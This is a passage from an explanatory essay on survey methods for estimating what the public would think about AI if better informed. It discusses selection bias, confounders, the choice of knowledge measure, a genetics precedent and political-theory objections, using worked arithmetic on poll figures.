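This is a little higher than 15% because most of the experts were men.

### How selection could produce the whole gap

Suppose that using AI has no effect on how anxious people are. Out of 1,000 people, 400 are more anxious than hopeful about AI and 600 are not. Anxious people are less inclined to use it, so only 36% of them become frequent users, compared with 69% of the others:

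- anxious frequent users: 0.36 × 400 = 144
- other frequent users: 0.69 × 600 = 414

That makes 26% of frequent users anxious (144 of 558) and 58% of everyone else (256 of 442), matching Navigator's figures. But if all 1,000 people started using AI every day, 400 would still be anxious, so the rough estimate of a 14-point fall would be entirely wrong.

Selection could also explain the gap between experts and the public. Very few people become AI experts, so those who are more concerned than excited would only have to be about six times less likely than other people to do so:

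(85 / 49) / (15 / 51) ≈ 5.9

That is a large difference, but not an absurd one for a choice of career.

There is direct evidence that worry keeps people away from AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 2,502 adults who didn't use chatbots why they didn't. Major reasons included concern about how their personal information would be used (54%) and distrust of chatbots' accuracy (45%). Only 29% gave not knowing how to use chatbots as a major reason. The most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), which may or may not be related to worry.

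*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found a similar link among students at an elite college. The researchers asked students what had influenced their use of AI, and used software to score how positive their answers sounded. Between 69% and 85% of students with negative scores used AI for academic work, compared with 87% to 100% of those with positive scores. However, finding AI useful may have led students to write about it more warmly.

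Using AI probably affects people's attitudes to it. In a British experiment, people who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI on several issues and didn't think their jobs were at greater risk. Selection may therefore explain only part of the gap, but the polls can't show how much.

Without assumptions about how frequent AI users differ from other people, Navigator's figures give only a wide range for how anxious the public would be if everyone used AI frequently. Frequent users make up 56% of respondents, and 26% of them are anxious, which contributes about 15 points to the total. If the other 44% became frequent users, anywhere from none to all of them could be anxious, so overall anxiety could be anywhere from 15% to 59%. By the same reasoning, support for more regulation could be anywhere from 35% to 79%. The extremes are implausible, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

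Selection can also hide an effect. Suppose that frequent use makes people 5 points more likely to want regulation, but that the people who take it up were less keen on regulation to begin with (57%, compared with 71% of everyone else). Frequent users would then be at 62%, as in Navigator's survey. If everyone else became a frequent user too, their support would rise to 76%, and overall support would be

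0.56 × 62 + 0.44 × 76 ≈ 68%

In the rough estimate, support falls from 66% to 62%, but in this example it rises. A small gap between users and other people therefore does not prove that knowledge or experience has no effect on views on regulation.

Recent changes in opinion are another reason for caution. In December 2025, half of Navigator Research's respondents used AI tools at least weekly, and by October 2026 about 56% seem to have been frequent users. If use caused the 9-point gap on regulation, this growth would have lowered support for more regulation by about half a point. Support rose by 6 points, so other influences must have mattered far more.

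### Gender, income, age and a stake in AI

Confounders can bias the estimates in either direction. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, men were more likely than women to have heard or read a lot about AI (55% against 41%) and less likely to expect it to have a negative impact on society (36% against 43%). People with high incomes had also heard more than people with low incomes (60% against 44%) and were less negative (33% against 40%). Gender and income could therefore make knowledge appear to reduce worry even if it doesn't.

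Age biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Adults under 30 were much more likely than those aged 65 and over to have heard a lot about AI (61% against 36%), but they were also more negative about its impact (48% against 35%). An analysis that ignored age could miss a real calming effect of knowledge, because many of the people who know most about AI belong to the most negative age group.

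A personal stake in AI is harder to deal with. Far more experts than members of the public expected to benefit personally (76% against 24%). Suppose that nobody who expects to benefit is more concerned than excited, and that 67% of everyone else is, whether or not they are experts. The overall shares would be

- public: 0.76 × 67 ≈ 51%
- experts: 0.24 × 67 ≈ 16%

These almost match the real figures of 51% and 15%. The assumption is extreme, since someone can expect to benefit from AI and still fear what it will do to other people. But differences in expected benefit could account for much of the gap.

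Whether this undermines the estimate depends on why experts expect to benefit from AI. Some may understand better than other people what AI can do for them, and teaching could give the public that understanding. Others may expect to benefit because they work in AI, and teaching people about AI wouldn't give them jobs in the field. A regression that adjusts for expected benefit would remove both influences, even though the first is an effect of knowledge.

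### Which knowledge to raise

Even with perfect data, the answer would depend heavily on what researchers chose to use as K in the equation. If everyone answered Pew like the people who had heard or read a lot about AI, the share expecting a negative impact on society would fall only from 40% to 39%. The share expecting a positive impact would rise from 16% to 20%, mainly because fewer people would be unsure.

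Raising test scores would reduce fear a little. Judging by the link that Tully and colleagues found (0.09 points less fear per right answer), raising everyone from the average score of 12.6 to the full 17 would lower fear by

(17 − 12.6) × 0.09 ≈ 0.4 points on a seven-point scale

Knowledge of the safety arguments might have the opposite effect. On one question in Grace and colleagues' survey, the AI researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave catastrophe a higher probability than the others did. Nobody has comparable figures for the public, but the same method could evidently estimate that a better-informed public would be calmer or more frightened, depending on which kind of knowledge is considered.

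It is hard to estimate what the public would think if it had more of every kind of knowledge at once, because very few people combine technical training with a good knowledge of the safety arguments, and those few differ from the public in other ways. The data may include no retired bus drivers with both kinds of knowledge, for example, so a prediction for one would depend almost entirely on the form of the equation the researchers chose.

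### Applications to genetics and AI

Researchers have used the method to study opinion about another disputed technology, genetics. Using British surveys from 1999 and 2000, they estimated what people would think about gene therapy, the use of genetic data and genetic research in general if everyone knew as much as the best-informed members of the public. They made separate estimates for general scientific knowledge and for knowledge of modern genetics.

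Knowledge did seem to matter, but its relationship to opinion depended on the particular use of genetics and on people's social background, so the results didn't support a simple deficit model. If AI is similar, a single figure for "informed opinion on AI" would hide a lot of variation, since knowledge could make people less worried about medical diagnosis but more worried about facial recognition.

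Nobody seems to have applied the full method to AI. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) comes close to the first step. It uses a regression to compare the impact that users and non-users of generative AI expect AI to have, adjusting for characteristics including age, gender, income, education and political ideology. But the paper doesn't estimate what opinion would be if everyone used AI, and it warns that a single survey can't distinguish the effect of using AI from differences that already existed between users and non-users.

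*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) does estimate what a different public would think, but it changes people's optimism about AI instead of their knowledge. Participants had discussed a policy on how AI should handle medical advice. They were more optimistic than the American public, and optimists liked the policy more:

| View of AI | Participants | US public | Support for the policy |
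| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More excited than concerned | 31% | 10% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 43% | 36% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 26% | 52% | 54% |

Weighting the three groups by their shares among participants gives 75% support, while weighting them by their shares among the public gives about 66%. The paper notes that this correction assumes excitement is the only relevant difference between participants and the public. The estimates based on frequent users and experts similarly assume that knowledge is the only relevant difference, which is no more likely to be true.

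Applying this method properly to AI would cost little, because some existing surveys include a knowledge test, background characteristics and questions about fear. It would adjust for measured confounders such as age and income, but not for selection.

### Is informed opinion the public's real opinion?

Some political theorists think people's interests are what they would want if they were fully informed. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge's version, in which people would know, before making a choice, what they'd learn from living with the consequences of each option. This view has some appeal. Someone who opposes an AI law because they wrongly believe it bans chatbots would probably prefer politicians to act on the opinion they'd have if they knew what the law said.

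The method is also more democratic than asking experts. It counts women and people with low incomes in proportion to their numbers, even though they tend to have heard less about AI, and it allows their informed opinions to differ from those of well-informed rich men. A government that followed AI experts instead would be relying on a group that is mostly male and mostly expects to benefit from AI.

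But no survey can measure the knowledge Mansbridge has in mind, because nobody has lived through the consequences of advanced AI. The best-informed people still disagree about whether it will be a disaster. Even if everyone got full marks on a quiz about training data, most of that uncertainty would remain.

Opinions on AI also depend on values and trust, which more knowledge may not change. Two people can agree on how likely AI is to eliminate jobs and disagree about whether cheaper goods are worth the lost jobs. A worker who distrusts AI companies may have good reasons that no knowledge test covers. Treating the simulated opinion as the real one would let whoever wrote the test overrule that worker.

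Finally, learning facts may not change people's opinions for long, or at all. Dowling, Henderson and Miller (2020), in *Knowledge Persists, Opinions Drift*, gave people facts about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, and surveyed them three times. Their beliefs about the law remained more accurate, but their opinions of it typically drifted back within a few weeks. Similarly, a civics curriculum taught American high school students more about constitutional rights without increasing their support for civil liberties. If people reacted to facts about AI in the same way, the public could learn much more about it and end up about as worried as before.
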